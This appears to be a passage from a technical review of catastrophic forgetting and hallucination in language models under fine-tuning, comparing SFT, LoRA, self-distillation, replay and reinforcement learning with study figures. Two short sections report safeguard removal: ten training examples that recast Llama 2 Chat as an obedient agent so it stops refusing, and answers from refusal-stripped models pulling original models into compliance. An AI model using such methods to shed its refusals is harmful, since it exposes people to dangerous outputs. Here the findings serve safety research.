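Training only on the facts a model knows best is a mistake. Models trained on HighlyKnown examples scored 40.5% on the full test, while models trained on MaybeKnown examples scored 43.6% and did just as well on HighlyKnown questions. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts also cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 4–5%.

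Training on MaybeKnown facts also causes some forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B on only these facts, and 7,144 of its 34,426 HighlyKnown facts dropped to a lower category. Some would have dropped anyway, because the model's answers vary from one test to the next. The total number of HighlyKnown facts still rose to 49,959, because many of the training facts moved up to that category. Li and colleagues then trained the model again on facts that had newly become MaybeKnown, mixed with some HighlyKnown facts to limit forgetting. They report that this increased the knowledge gained in that stage by 24%.

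A developer can also keep the unknown questions and replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the half-and-half training set. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stop and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all the questions, the results are:

| Training, at the early stop | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
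| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

For every 100 questions, the change removed 34.6 errors and lost 6.7 right answers. It is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than about 0.2 times as much as a right answer. Longer training did little further harm, since accuracy on the attempted questions stayed at 61.8% after 50 passes.

Another option is to freeze the parts of the model that take in facts most readily. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention parts of the 1.5-billion-weight model, it learned to answer the questions but learned only 1% of the new facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at 93.1%. In the two larger models, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting. To prevent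 it, the researchers had to train only one of the attention part's weight matrices and freeze everything else. A developer who freezes parts of a model should check how many new facts it still learns, because forgetting rose with that number in every version they tried.

### Remedies when the new facts are the purpose

Early stopping, filtering and freezing protect old facts by keeping new ones out. A developer who wants the model to learn the new facts needs a different method. Kaplan and colleagues compared several methods on the same 16,000 examples. For each alternative to self-distillation, they used the best setting they found.

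| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Elastic weight consolidation puts the largest penalties on changes to the weights that matter most for known facts. With a much stronger penalty, the model got 86.9% of the held-out facts right but learned only 44.4% of the new ones. LoRA recovered about 5 of the 15 lost points.

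Self-distillation kept the loss to about 2 points from the 93% peak. The procedure is:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of this model as the teacher.
3. Continue training on the known and new facts together, adding a penalty when the model's output probabilities move away from the teacher's.

The penalty is the KL divergence of the teacher from the model in training, computed at every token of the training examples. Kaplan and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 1. Lower values allowed more forgetting, and higher ones slowed learning of new facts. The timing of the copy also matters, because a teacher copied before the first pass has not learned the format and one copied during later passes has begun to forget.

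This teacher is just an earlier version of the model, whereas the teacher in prompt distillation is given the document containing the new facts. The training examples are also fixed, while in on-policy self-distillation the model generates its own.

The associative-memory account suggests why a penalty on outputs works better than one on weights. A penalty on weights limits how far the weights move in total, but not in which direction, so training can still raise Greece's score for Milan. A penalty on outputs acts on the scores directly. Kaplan and colleagues ran a test with 10,000 name-like places. When they applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, the model lost about 3 points. With 76 random tokens instead, it lost about 10, as much as with ordinary SFT. The benefit thus comes from preserving the ranking of the plausible answers.

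Self-distillation and attention-only training also worked on the Alpaca instructions, in which the facts are incidental. Ordinary SFT ended 2.6 points below the starting accuracy on held-out facts, while self-distillation ended 3.1 points above it and attention-only training 4.3 points above. On AlpacaEval, ordinary SFT scored 50.5%, self-distillation 52.3% and attention-only training 47.2%. The test had only 200 instructions, so the first two scores are too close to separate, but attention-only training seems to have reduced quality somewhat.

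A developer can also reduce the damage by changing the order of the training data. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and put known facts at the end, a method they call KnownPatch. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on their question sets came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in random order gave lower accuracy, so the order helped as well as the mixture. Before relying on this method, a developer should check that the model can still answer questions about the new facts after the final stage.

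Zhang and colleagues used a similar method, rehearsal with a penalty. While teaching a model false updates, they penalized it for departing from its original outputs on 100 popular facts. This reduced the share of known facts that Qwen3.5-9B got wrong after training from 89.7% to 41.4%. Using 100 randomly chosen facts reduced it to 48.3%, so most of the benefit came from rehearsing known facts rather than from choosing popular ones.

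### How much a LoRA adapter can hold

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model forgets old facts when it learns new ones through LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with an adapter of rank 1, the narrowest possible. It learned 500 new facts almost perfectly, and 98% of them when given 3,000. The researchers then retested 2,732 facts that the original model had always answered correctly and counted how many the adapted model never answered correctly.

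| New facts taught | No known facts added | One known fact per new fact | Ten known facts per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 153 |
| 10 | 409 | 709 | 512 |
| 50 | 392 | 275 | 501 |
| 100 | 314 | 425 | 618 |
| 500 | not reported | 802 | 1,134 |

Training the model on ten new facts made it forget 409 others, or 15% of those it had answered most reliably. The losses don't rise steadily with the number of new facts, partly because the smallest training sets taught the model to repeat some of their answers habitually. After training on ten facts, it answered "Alençon" 9,393 times, while the original model's most common answer appeared 661 times.

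Adding ten known facts per new one increased the losses wherever the table allows a comparison. This seems to conflict with Dang and colleagues' finding that known facts helped. One possible reason is that the mixture had eleven times as many examples and so took eleven times as many training steps, at a learning rate twenty times that of Kaplan and colleagues. At 3,000 new facts, the ten-to-one mixture reduced the overall decline in known facts, but the model learned only 48% of the new ones. Pletenev and colleagues still favour mixing in known facts, because they judge that it gave the most gains and the fewest losses when they counted facts that moved between knowledge categories. Those counts support the advice only for some mixtures. On general benchmarks, ten known facts per new one lowered the MMLU score significantly, and training on paraphrases of the new facts did better on TruthfulQA.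 A developer should therefore test the proportion of known to new facts.

Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, used adapters with ranks from 2 to 1,024 to teach two 8-billion-weight models invented phone numbers and false replacements for known facts. Larger adapters, those with higher rank, could hold more, but at every rank accuracy fell once the adapter held too much. Low ranks stored the most per trained weight. The format of the training data also mattered. When the researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B the contents of recent research papers, training on questions and answers about a paper gave a score of 5.9 on their test, compared with 3.2 for training on the paper's original text.

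Back and colleagues also divided the phone numbers among several small adapters, which did better than a single adapter of the same total size when the system always loaded the right adapter for each question. When the material was research papers and an ordinary search chose the adapter, the system sometimes did worse than one adapter holding everything. Separate adapters can help preserve old facts, because the software can load no adapter when a question needs none of the new material, and the model then answers exactly as it did before training. But choosing the adapter is a retrieval problem, and a developer who has solved it could often retrieve the document instead.

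### Erased or only harder to recall

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the fact is gone from the weights or the model just failed to retrieve it. Gekhman and colleagues chose not to distinguish these cases and counted them together. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that interference may make a fact harder to retrieve without erasing it, and they cite other studies in which models answered wrongly even though their internal states contained the right answer.

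KnownPatch offers more direct evidence. The people in the test never appeared in the fine-tuning data, even in the final stage of known facts. After long training on unknown facts, that short final stage brought accuracy on the test people close to its normal level, so the facts about them must have survived in the weights. Accuracy also recovered substantially when the final stage left out one attribute entirely, so the model did not need a reminder of how to answer that kind of question. Dang and colleagues conclude that the known facts restore attention to names rather than replay lost knowledge.

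These runs were short, usually three passes over the data. They don't show that facts survive 50 passes, or training on a million new facts about similar names. A developer can check a particular model by repeating the SliCK test after training. If the right answer still appears under some prompts or among the sampled answers, the fact is at least partly accessible. In the study by Li and colleagues, 7,144 HighlyKnown facts fell to a lower category, but the model still answered 3,952 of them correctly under some prompts.

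The repair depends on whether the forgotten facts are still in the weights. If they are, a short final stage of training on known facts may restore thousands of them at once. If training has erased them, the developer has to teach them again, have the model retrieve them from documents, or go back to an earlier copy of the model.

### What the definition of hallucination leaves out

Like Kaplan and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues count only failures on questions the model could answer before, which makes forgetting and hallucination the same event by definition. The finding that learning new facts causes these failures is still real, but it doesn't show whether false answers became more common overall.

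False answers may become less common, because each new fact the model learns can replace a false answer with a true one. Suppose users ask only about the new facts in the Kaplan experiment and about facts the model knew well. Ordinary SFT raises accuracy on the new facts from about 0% to 94.6% and lowers it on the old ones from 93% to 78%. If x is the share of questions about new facts, the gain is 94.6x and the loss is 15(1 − x), which are equal when x is about 14%. Above that share, the model gives fewer false answers overall despite the forgetting. With self-distillation, the break-even share is about 2%. These figures assume that users phrase their questions as the training examples did, which favours the new facts.

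The narrow definition also leaves out questions the model could never answer. In the half-and-half run by Gekhman and colleagues, 57.0% of all test answers were wrong at the early stop and 61.2% were wrong after 50 passes. Learning the new facts raised the error rate, but most of the errors were already present at the early stop.

Behaviour copying matters more for questions about facts the model never knew. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts the model knew well, so they couldn't detect whether it had become more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer. Pletenev and colleagues found such a change. The original Llama model declined 3,189 of their 21,036 questions, about 15%. After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. Training on a few known facts might have had the same effect, since those examples also train the model to answer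 every time. A developer who teaches a model new facts should therefore retest it on questions it used to decline, as well as on those it used to get right.

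## Supervised fine-tuning for a skill or a field

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach a model a skill or a field rather than to add facts. They may want it to solve competition mathematics, call software tools, fill in a form or answer legal questions. The main risk is that the model loses general abilities, such as following instructions or replying in the user's language, and two papers from late 2026 disagree about how large that risk is. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT lowered general scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that SFT can teach a new task with little or no forgetting if the developer considers old abilities when choosing the training settings.

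### Thirty-three points or almost none

Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They downloaded eight mathematics models and eight coding models published by other developers, and trained three more to estimate the nutritional content of meals. The mathematics models averaged 56.0% accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, compared with 11.3% for the originals. But they averaged 52.7% on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 71.3% for the originals.

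Joshi and colleagues repeated runs from *Retaining by Doing* in which SFT had caused severe forgetting, then trained again with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size (the number of examples used for each training step). Every run made two passes over the data. The table shows changes in percentage points, with the other abilities averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model and new task | Higher rate: new task | Higher rate: other abilities | Lower rate: new task | Lower rate: other abilities |
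|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 |

On MMLU, both models learned more with the gentler settings, and most of the forgetting disappeared. On IFEval, the larger model scored 4.4 points lower on the new skill with these settings but 24.3 points higher elsewhere.

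### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains little of the disagreement, because all 16 downloaded models came from the Qwen2.5 family and Joshi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for their main comparison.

Selection probably explains part of it, because someone who publishes a mathematics model is likely to have picked the version that was best at mathematics. Joshi and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice by training Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions. The settings with the best chemistry score raised that score by 36.8 points and lowered general ability by 8.5 points. Settings chosen for both chemistry and general ability raised the chemistry score by 34.6 points and lowered general ability by 1.4.

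A high learning rate can't explain the nutrition models' results. Tang and colleagues trained them at 1 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate that caused no average loss in the first row of the table. But they used much more data, and it was narrow. They made ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions, or 400,000 examples in total, while the chemistry run made two passes over 2,674 questions, or about 5,300. The nutrition prompt included instructions to reply in the language of the description and to point out any input unrelated to food. Every training example was in English and about food, so the models weren't penalized for ignoring these instructions, and they largely learned to ignore them.

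The downloaded models had mostly been trained on long written-out reasoning. This training also changes how a model responds to everything else. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test whose answers are a few words long, the coding models wrote about 10,800 tokens per question.

The two papers also test different things. The 33.2-point loss is an unweighted average of 11 measures, two of which apply only to the nutrition models. Those models' rate of replying in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, and their rate of recognising non-food inputs fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. Without these two measures, the average loss is 23.7 points. Seven of the 11 measures test whether a response follows an instruction, such as writing exactly three comment lines in a program. Scores on those seven fell by 40 points on average, while scores on the other four, which test reading and planning, fell by 21.

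Joshi and colleagues average scores across nine abilities in their main experiments, and they test four of these by multiple choice, where scores usually change little. The two papers' results are closer on IFEval, which both use. The mathematics models lost 19 points on it and the coding models lost 30. With settings chosen for retention, Qwen2.5-7B lost 9 points after training on chemistry, 7 after tool use and 23 after bar-exam law. The papers score IFEval slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.

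Both findings can therefore be correct. Careful tuning can nearly eliminate the average loss when the training is short, but nobody has shown that it does so when a model learns long reasoning or sees hundreds of thousands of similar examples. A direct test would be to retrain the nutrition models with a range of learning rates and numbers of passes, then choose among them for retention. Until then, anyone who downloads a specialised model has reason to test whether its general abilities have suffered.

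### Learning rate, passes and batch size

The learning rate had the clearest effect in the experiments by Joshi and colleagues. They tried seven rates on Qwen2.5-7B, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴. Raising the rate improved the new skill up to a point, but it also increased forgetting. Among rates that gave a new-task score within three points of the best, the loss of general ability could range from mild to catastrophic, so a developer can't judge forgetting from the new-task score alone.

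To choose between runs, they use

combined score = change on the new task + average change in old abilities.

This gives the new task as much weight as all the old abilities together. For bar-exam law, the run with the highest combined score gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost an average of 9.9 on the old abilities. It lost 19 points on the MATH benchmark and 23 on IFEval, but these two losses together lowered the combined score by less than five points because the formula averages over nine abilities. A developer who needs math or instruction following should set a separate limit on how much of that ability can be lost.

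The law results also show that careful tuning doesn't always remove the trade-off. When Joshi and colleagues allowed an average loss of at most two points, the best SFT run gained only 7.3 points in law. Under the same limit, SFT could still achieve almost its full gain in chemistry and most of it in tool use. The tool-use result is less certain because the researchers chose the settings and measured the result on the same 97 questions.

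**Number of passes.** Training for longer at a low learning rate didn't fully make up for the lower rate. In chemistry, a third pass improved the new skill slightly and changed forgetting little, but the model still trailed the best two-pass runs at higher rates. Stopping early does little to prevent forgetting when the rate is too high, because severe forgetting began early in training. It is more useful for limiting the harm from training on unknown facts, because a model learns those late.

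**Batch size.** At low learning rates, models trained with batches of 16 generally learned the new task at least as well as those trained with larger batches, without forgetting more. For a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches mean more steps. In the first row of the table, the gentle run took eight times as many steps as the harmful one, at a fifth of the learning rate. It could have moved the weights further in total, yet it forgot less. This suggests that large steps cause more forgetting than many small ones, although the runs differed in both learning rate and batch size.

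Joshi and colleagues found no easy way to detect harmful runs during training. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task distinguished them from safe runs. They don't report trying KL divergence on the new task, which predicted forgetting well in *RL's Razor*.

They offer a shorter search instead:

1. Start with a batch size of 16 and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
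2. Measure the average loss of old abilities. If it exceeds two points, try lower rates. Otherwise, try higher ones.
3. Halve the remaining range each time until no rates are left, and keep the run with the highest combined score.
4. Try the next larger batch size at that rate, and continue only if the combined score improves.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the same settings as the full search for chemistry and tool use, but for law its settings had a combined score 2.7 points lower. Using only three benchmarks, MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests, led to the same settings as testing all nine abilities. The tests of these nine abilities do not check whether a model still replies in the user's language or recognises an irrelevant input, so a developer should add tests for such failures.

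### LoRA, weight averaging and old data

The best-known result on LoRA is the title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. The two effects may be connected, because an adapter that learns less of the new task has less opportunity to damage old abilities. Lowering the learning rate in full training can have the same effect. A fair comparison would tune both methods and check which forgets less for an equal gain on the new task, but Joshi and colleagues leave LoRA to future work.

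In later tests by Kaplan and colleagues and by Pletenev and colleagues, LoRA gave only partial protection, but these tests covered facts, not skills such as following instructions. LoRA's more dependable advantage is that the developer can switch the adapter off for requests that don't need it.

Mixing old training data into the new, known as replay or rehearsal, trains the model to keep its earlier behaviour. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared replay with two alternatives in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*. They first trained Llama 2 7B on the Alpaca instructions, then on Open-Platypus, a set of reasoning questions. The second stage lowered the model's average score on general tests from 51.9 to 45.2. Replay raised the average to 48.1, recovering about 40% of the loss.

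Weight averaging, which blends the weights from before and after training, brought it to 51.0. Averaging can also remove part of the new skill, because the earlier weights lacked it. The third method, sharpness-aware minimization, scored 52.2. At each step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the correction from there. This favours weights that still work well after small changes. But each step takes about twice as much computation, so Li and colleagues trained for one pass over the data with this method and two with ordinary training. Some of its advantage may come from the shorter training.

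Replay requires data that developers often don't have, because companies that release models rarely publish all their training data. One substitute is to collect general requests and have the original model answer them. Kujanpää and colleagues similarly protected old abilities by mixing general instructions into prompt distillation.

### Giving the tuned model's answer to the original

A developer can also leave a fine-tuned model unchanged and have the original model write the final answer, a method Tang and colleagues call SFT-as-context. The fine-tuned model answers the request first. The original model then receives the request and that answer, with an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement.

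In one example, a user asks for the remainder of a polynomial division, with the answer entirely in lowercase. The original model answers in lowercase but makes an arithmetic error. The tuned model finds the right remainder but uses capital letters. Given the tuned model's answer, the original model keeps the calculation and rewrites it in lowercase.

The table compares the original models, the fine-tuned models and the combination. Each row is an average over the models for that field.

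| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Average error in meal estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| CoQA, conversational reading, coding models | 95.9% | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| Reply in the user's language | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |
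| Recognise non-food input | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

The combination keeps most of what each model does well. On mathematics problems with formatting rules, it solved the problem and followed the rules 30.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two models' answers would have achieved 27.2%.

A second try alone explains little of the improvement. When the original models were given their own first answers as context, their average error on English meal descriptions rose slightly, from 35.3 to 36.6. On descriptions in other languages, it fell from 85.6 to 77.4, but it fell further, to 63.6, when they were given the tuned models' answers. A tuned model's answers can also help an unrelated, stronger model. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error on English descriptions fell from 17.4 to 14.1 when it was given the answers of a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

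The method needs two models and two rounds of generation. For mathematics and coding, the second round produced at most 13% as many tokens as the first, because the tuned models had already reasoned at length. For English meal descriptions, the second round produced about twice as many tokens as the first. A developer who trained the skill as a LoRA adapter could save memory by using one copy of the model, with the adapter on for the first round and off for the second.

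A bad first answer can mislead the original model, much as a false passage can in retrieval. Tang and colleagues tested this with seven models that others had altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The originals complied with 17.4% of harmful requests and the altered versions with 71.1%. When given the altered models' answers, the originals complied with 62.3%. Tang and colleagues' instruction to leave a satisfactory answer unchanged, which they used for mathematics and coding, may encourage this. It should therefore also specify which safety rules and factual checks take priority.

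### Which abilities go first

Abilities that require the model to write its own response usually suffer most. Joshi and colleagues report the following scores for Qwen2.5-7B, using the settings with the highest combined score for each task.

| Test | Before | After chemistry | After law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 62.0 | 61.4 | 60.9 |
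| WinoGrande, multiple choice | 71.0 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 47.9 | 45.4 | 39.3 |
| IFEval, written response | 73.3 | 64.2 | 50.4 |
| Programming, written response | 60.1 | 65.9 | 45.4 |
| MATH, written response | 72.3 | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests, written response | 77.2 | 75.1 | 65.2 |

Training on law left the model's MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered its scores by about 15 points in programming and 19 in mathematics. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20–49 points on the written tests and 3–8 points on the multiple-choice tests.

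TruthfulQA is the exception among the multiple-choice tests. It measures whether the model chooses a true answer over common misconceptions, so it is directly relevant to hallucination. The score fell by 2.5 points after training on chemistry, 5.8 after tool use and 8.6 after law, and it also fell after all three on the 14-billion-weight version of the model. Even SFT tuned to limit forgetting can therefore make a model somewhat more likely to accept a falsehood outside the field it was trained for.

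A model can score lower on a written test without having lost the underlying ability. The MATH grader, for example, looks for the final answer in a box. The law training taught the model to put its answers inside a different marker, so some of the 19-point loss could come from correct solutions in the wrong format. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities with multiple-choice questions to separate lost knowledge from difficulty expressing it.

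### Losses that brief retraining reverses

Spurious forgetting occurs when a model performs worse on a task but still has the knowledge needed for it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful requests, and it refused all of them. After they trained it on ten examples that recast it as an obedient agent, it refused none. They then trained it on ten other harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and it refused about 99% of the test requests. Ten examples are far too few to teach safe behaviour from scratch, so the model must have kept the ability to refuse.

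They also ran a controlled experiment in which a small model learned facts about 100,000 invented people and then learned to answer questions about those facts. When they began training it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

To measure how much the model had retained, Zheng and colleagues took copies from different points in training, retrained each for one pass on questions about half of the people it had been trained on earlier, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% for the copy taken after those 150 steps and 96% for the copy taken at the end. The retraining data contained no facts about the people in the test, so retraining could only have restored the model's way of answering.

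Replaying 20% of the old data during training also restored performance. Freezing the model's lowest layers worked best among the tested methods that used no old data. It raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, still far below what retraining recovered.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory. All its keys have a component in common, for instance because the questions share a template. If the new answers also have something in common, training on them pushes every old representation in the same direction:

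rate of movement of an old fact = −α × average error on the new facts.

Here α is the strength of the common component, and the error has both a size and a direction in the model's internal space. The common component makes the model favour the kind of answer it is now learning, but it moves the old facts together, so the differences between them survive. Training also makes smaller changes that differ from fact to fact, and these build up slowly and do lasting damage.

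Palit and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, by teaching it new facts and then removing the single largest direction of change from each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Removing the largest direction also lowered recall of the new facts.

In some runs, the old facts came back without any repair. This happened when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with random employers, because the model eventually had to learn each one separately and training removed the shared push. If the new facts followed a pattern, such as car models made by carmakers, the push remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden. Examples of a skill or a format follow a pattern by design, so further training on them alone probably won't bring old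 abilities back, although Palit and colleagues tested only facts.

In their smaller experiments, a higher learning rate also made the temporary collapse deeper, so some of the forgetting that Joshi and colleagues measured at high rates may be reversible. Nobody has yet retrained those models to find out. A developer with a damaged model can test whether its abilities recover by collecting a few hundred general requests, training it briefly on the original model's answers to them, and retesting both the old abilities and the new skill. If the old scores stay low, it is better to train again from the original model at a lower learning rate.

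### Medical models and hallucination

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones and found that medical training was associated with more hallucination in that field. The general models gave hallucination-free answers in a median of 76.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for the medical models.

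Their tests come from Med-HALT, a benchmark designed to provoke false answers. Some questions are nonsense, some have no correct option, and some come with a suggested answer that may be wrong. Others ask for the title of a medical paper from its catalogue number, a task that depends heavily on how much a model has memorised.

The medical and general models also differ in size and age, so the gap doesn't show that medical training causes hallucination. The medical models that Kim and colleagues tested include MedAlpaca-13B, a 2023 model based on Llama. The general ones include OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.0 models, which are newer and were among the most capable available when they came out. A small, older model would probably do worse on these tests even without medical training.

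*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) argues that a difference in general performance can't explain the gap, because medical models scored 88.7% on ordinary performance and general models 85.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But medical training can raise a weak model's score on standard medical questions without making it better at spotting a nonsensical one, so similar scores don't rule out an effect of model size or age. In *MedVH*, models that interpret medical images also hallucinated more than general models but did better on standard medical tasks.

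Comparing a specialised model with the model it came from removes most of this confounding. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* makes this comparison for MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3. The version of MedGemma with 4 billion weights scored higher than Gemma 3 on 12 of 13 medical tests. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.1%. The exception was college biology, where accuracy fell from 77.8% to 70.8%. If a model answers every question, higher accuracy means fewer false answers, so specialising reduced errors on most of these tests. The tests don't measure whether the model can recognise a question that has no correct answer.

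In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma also did better at recalling knowledge than at open-ended work. It scored 87.4% on multiple-choice questions, among the highest results, but 81.7% on writing management plans, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96.2%. Claude is a larger, general model, and its size may explain much of the gap between the two models.

The nutrition models trained by Tang and colleagues are the clearest before-and-after case, because the researchers also tested them on irrelevant inputs. Fine-tuning more than halved the average error on English meal descriptions, but it raised the share of non-food inputs that the models failed to recognise as non-food from about 1% to 77%. Given "Hello, world!", a tuned model invented a carbohydrate value. The original model recognised that this wasn't a meal, so the invented value is both forgetting and hallucination, even though the training was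 meant to teach a skill.

A developer who specialises a model should therefore test it on irrelevant, unanswerable and misleading requests as well as on ordinary questions from the field. It is also sensible to add such requests to the training data, with answers that point out the problem. Tang and colleagues didn't test this, but Gekhman and colleagues found that SFT can teach a model to say "I don't know" when the training examples include that answer.

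## Choosing between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

For the same gain on a new task, reinforcement learning (RL) usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This is probably because RL trains the model on answers it has just written, which tends to keep the changes small. Some of the gap, however, comes from running SFT at a high learning rate. RL also needs a way to score answers, which many tasks lack. When a developer has only example answers, self-distillation offers similar protection against forgetting.

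### Forgetting at similar gains

For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, using the same requests for SFT and RL. In the SFT runs, the model learned to imitate example answers, written by DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. In the RL runs, a program gave each of the model's own answers a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. These runs used GRPO, a common RL algorithm that samples a group of answers to each request and compares their rewards, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

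As the RL runs improved on the new task, their average score on six older benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT runs lost more of their old abilities the more they improved. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep loss.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. Their SFT examples were correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows changes in percentage points. Countdown is a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

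| Model and new task | SFT: new task | SFT: other abilities | RL: new task | RL: other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

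SFT gained about seven points more than RL on IFEval, so the losses in those rows aren't compared at equal gains. On Countdown, RL gained far more than SFT and lost nothing.

Open-ended writing declined most. After SFT on Countdown, Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 41.6 to 0.0; after RL, it was 42.0. The zero probably means that the model had begun to treat every request as a number puzzle, not that it had lost all ability to write.

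### Why a model's own answers move it less

Most requests have many right answers, some closer than others to what the model would have written without further training. Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task to study this. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all right. They had also trained the network to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on those pictures.

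Suppose that the network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and the odd digits 0.2 in total. RL samples from these probabilities and rewards the even digits. If it removes the odd answers and keeps the even ones in proportion, each even digit ends at 0.2. The KL divergence of the new network from the old is then

5 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.16) = 0.22.

In one of the SFT versions, the label for every even digit was 0. A network that learns this perfectly gives 0 a probability of 1, and the divergence is

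ln(1/0.16) = 1.83.

Both networks always answer correctly, but the second has moved about eight times as far from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest always-correct distribution the model can represent. Real neural networks don't meet all the assumptions, so for them the proof describes a tendency.

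If forgetting depends on how close the trained model stays to the original, SFT on the correct answers closest to the original model's own should cause as little forgetting as RL. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the distribution of those answers exactly. A network trained with ordinary SFT on labels sampled from it forgot less than one trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting, so the choice of answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

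RL also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely. To separate this from the effect of sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues trained language models on the chemistry task with GRPO, SFT and two other methods. RL that used only right answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. Training on both right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty from RL also made little difference, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval.

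### A model with two peaks

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simulation in which all of a model's possible outputs lie on a line. Three quarters of the probability forms a peak around −3.5, which represents the model's old abilities. The other quarter forms a peak around 0.5, which represents its first attempts at the new task. In the ideal model, the old peak is almost unchanged, at −3, but the new peak is at 3.5.

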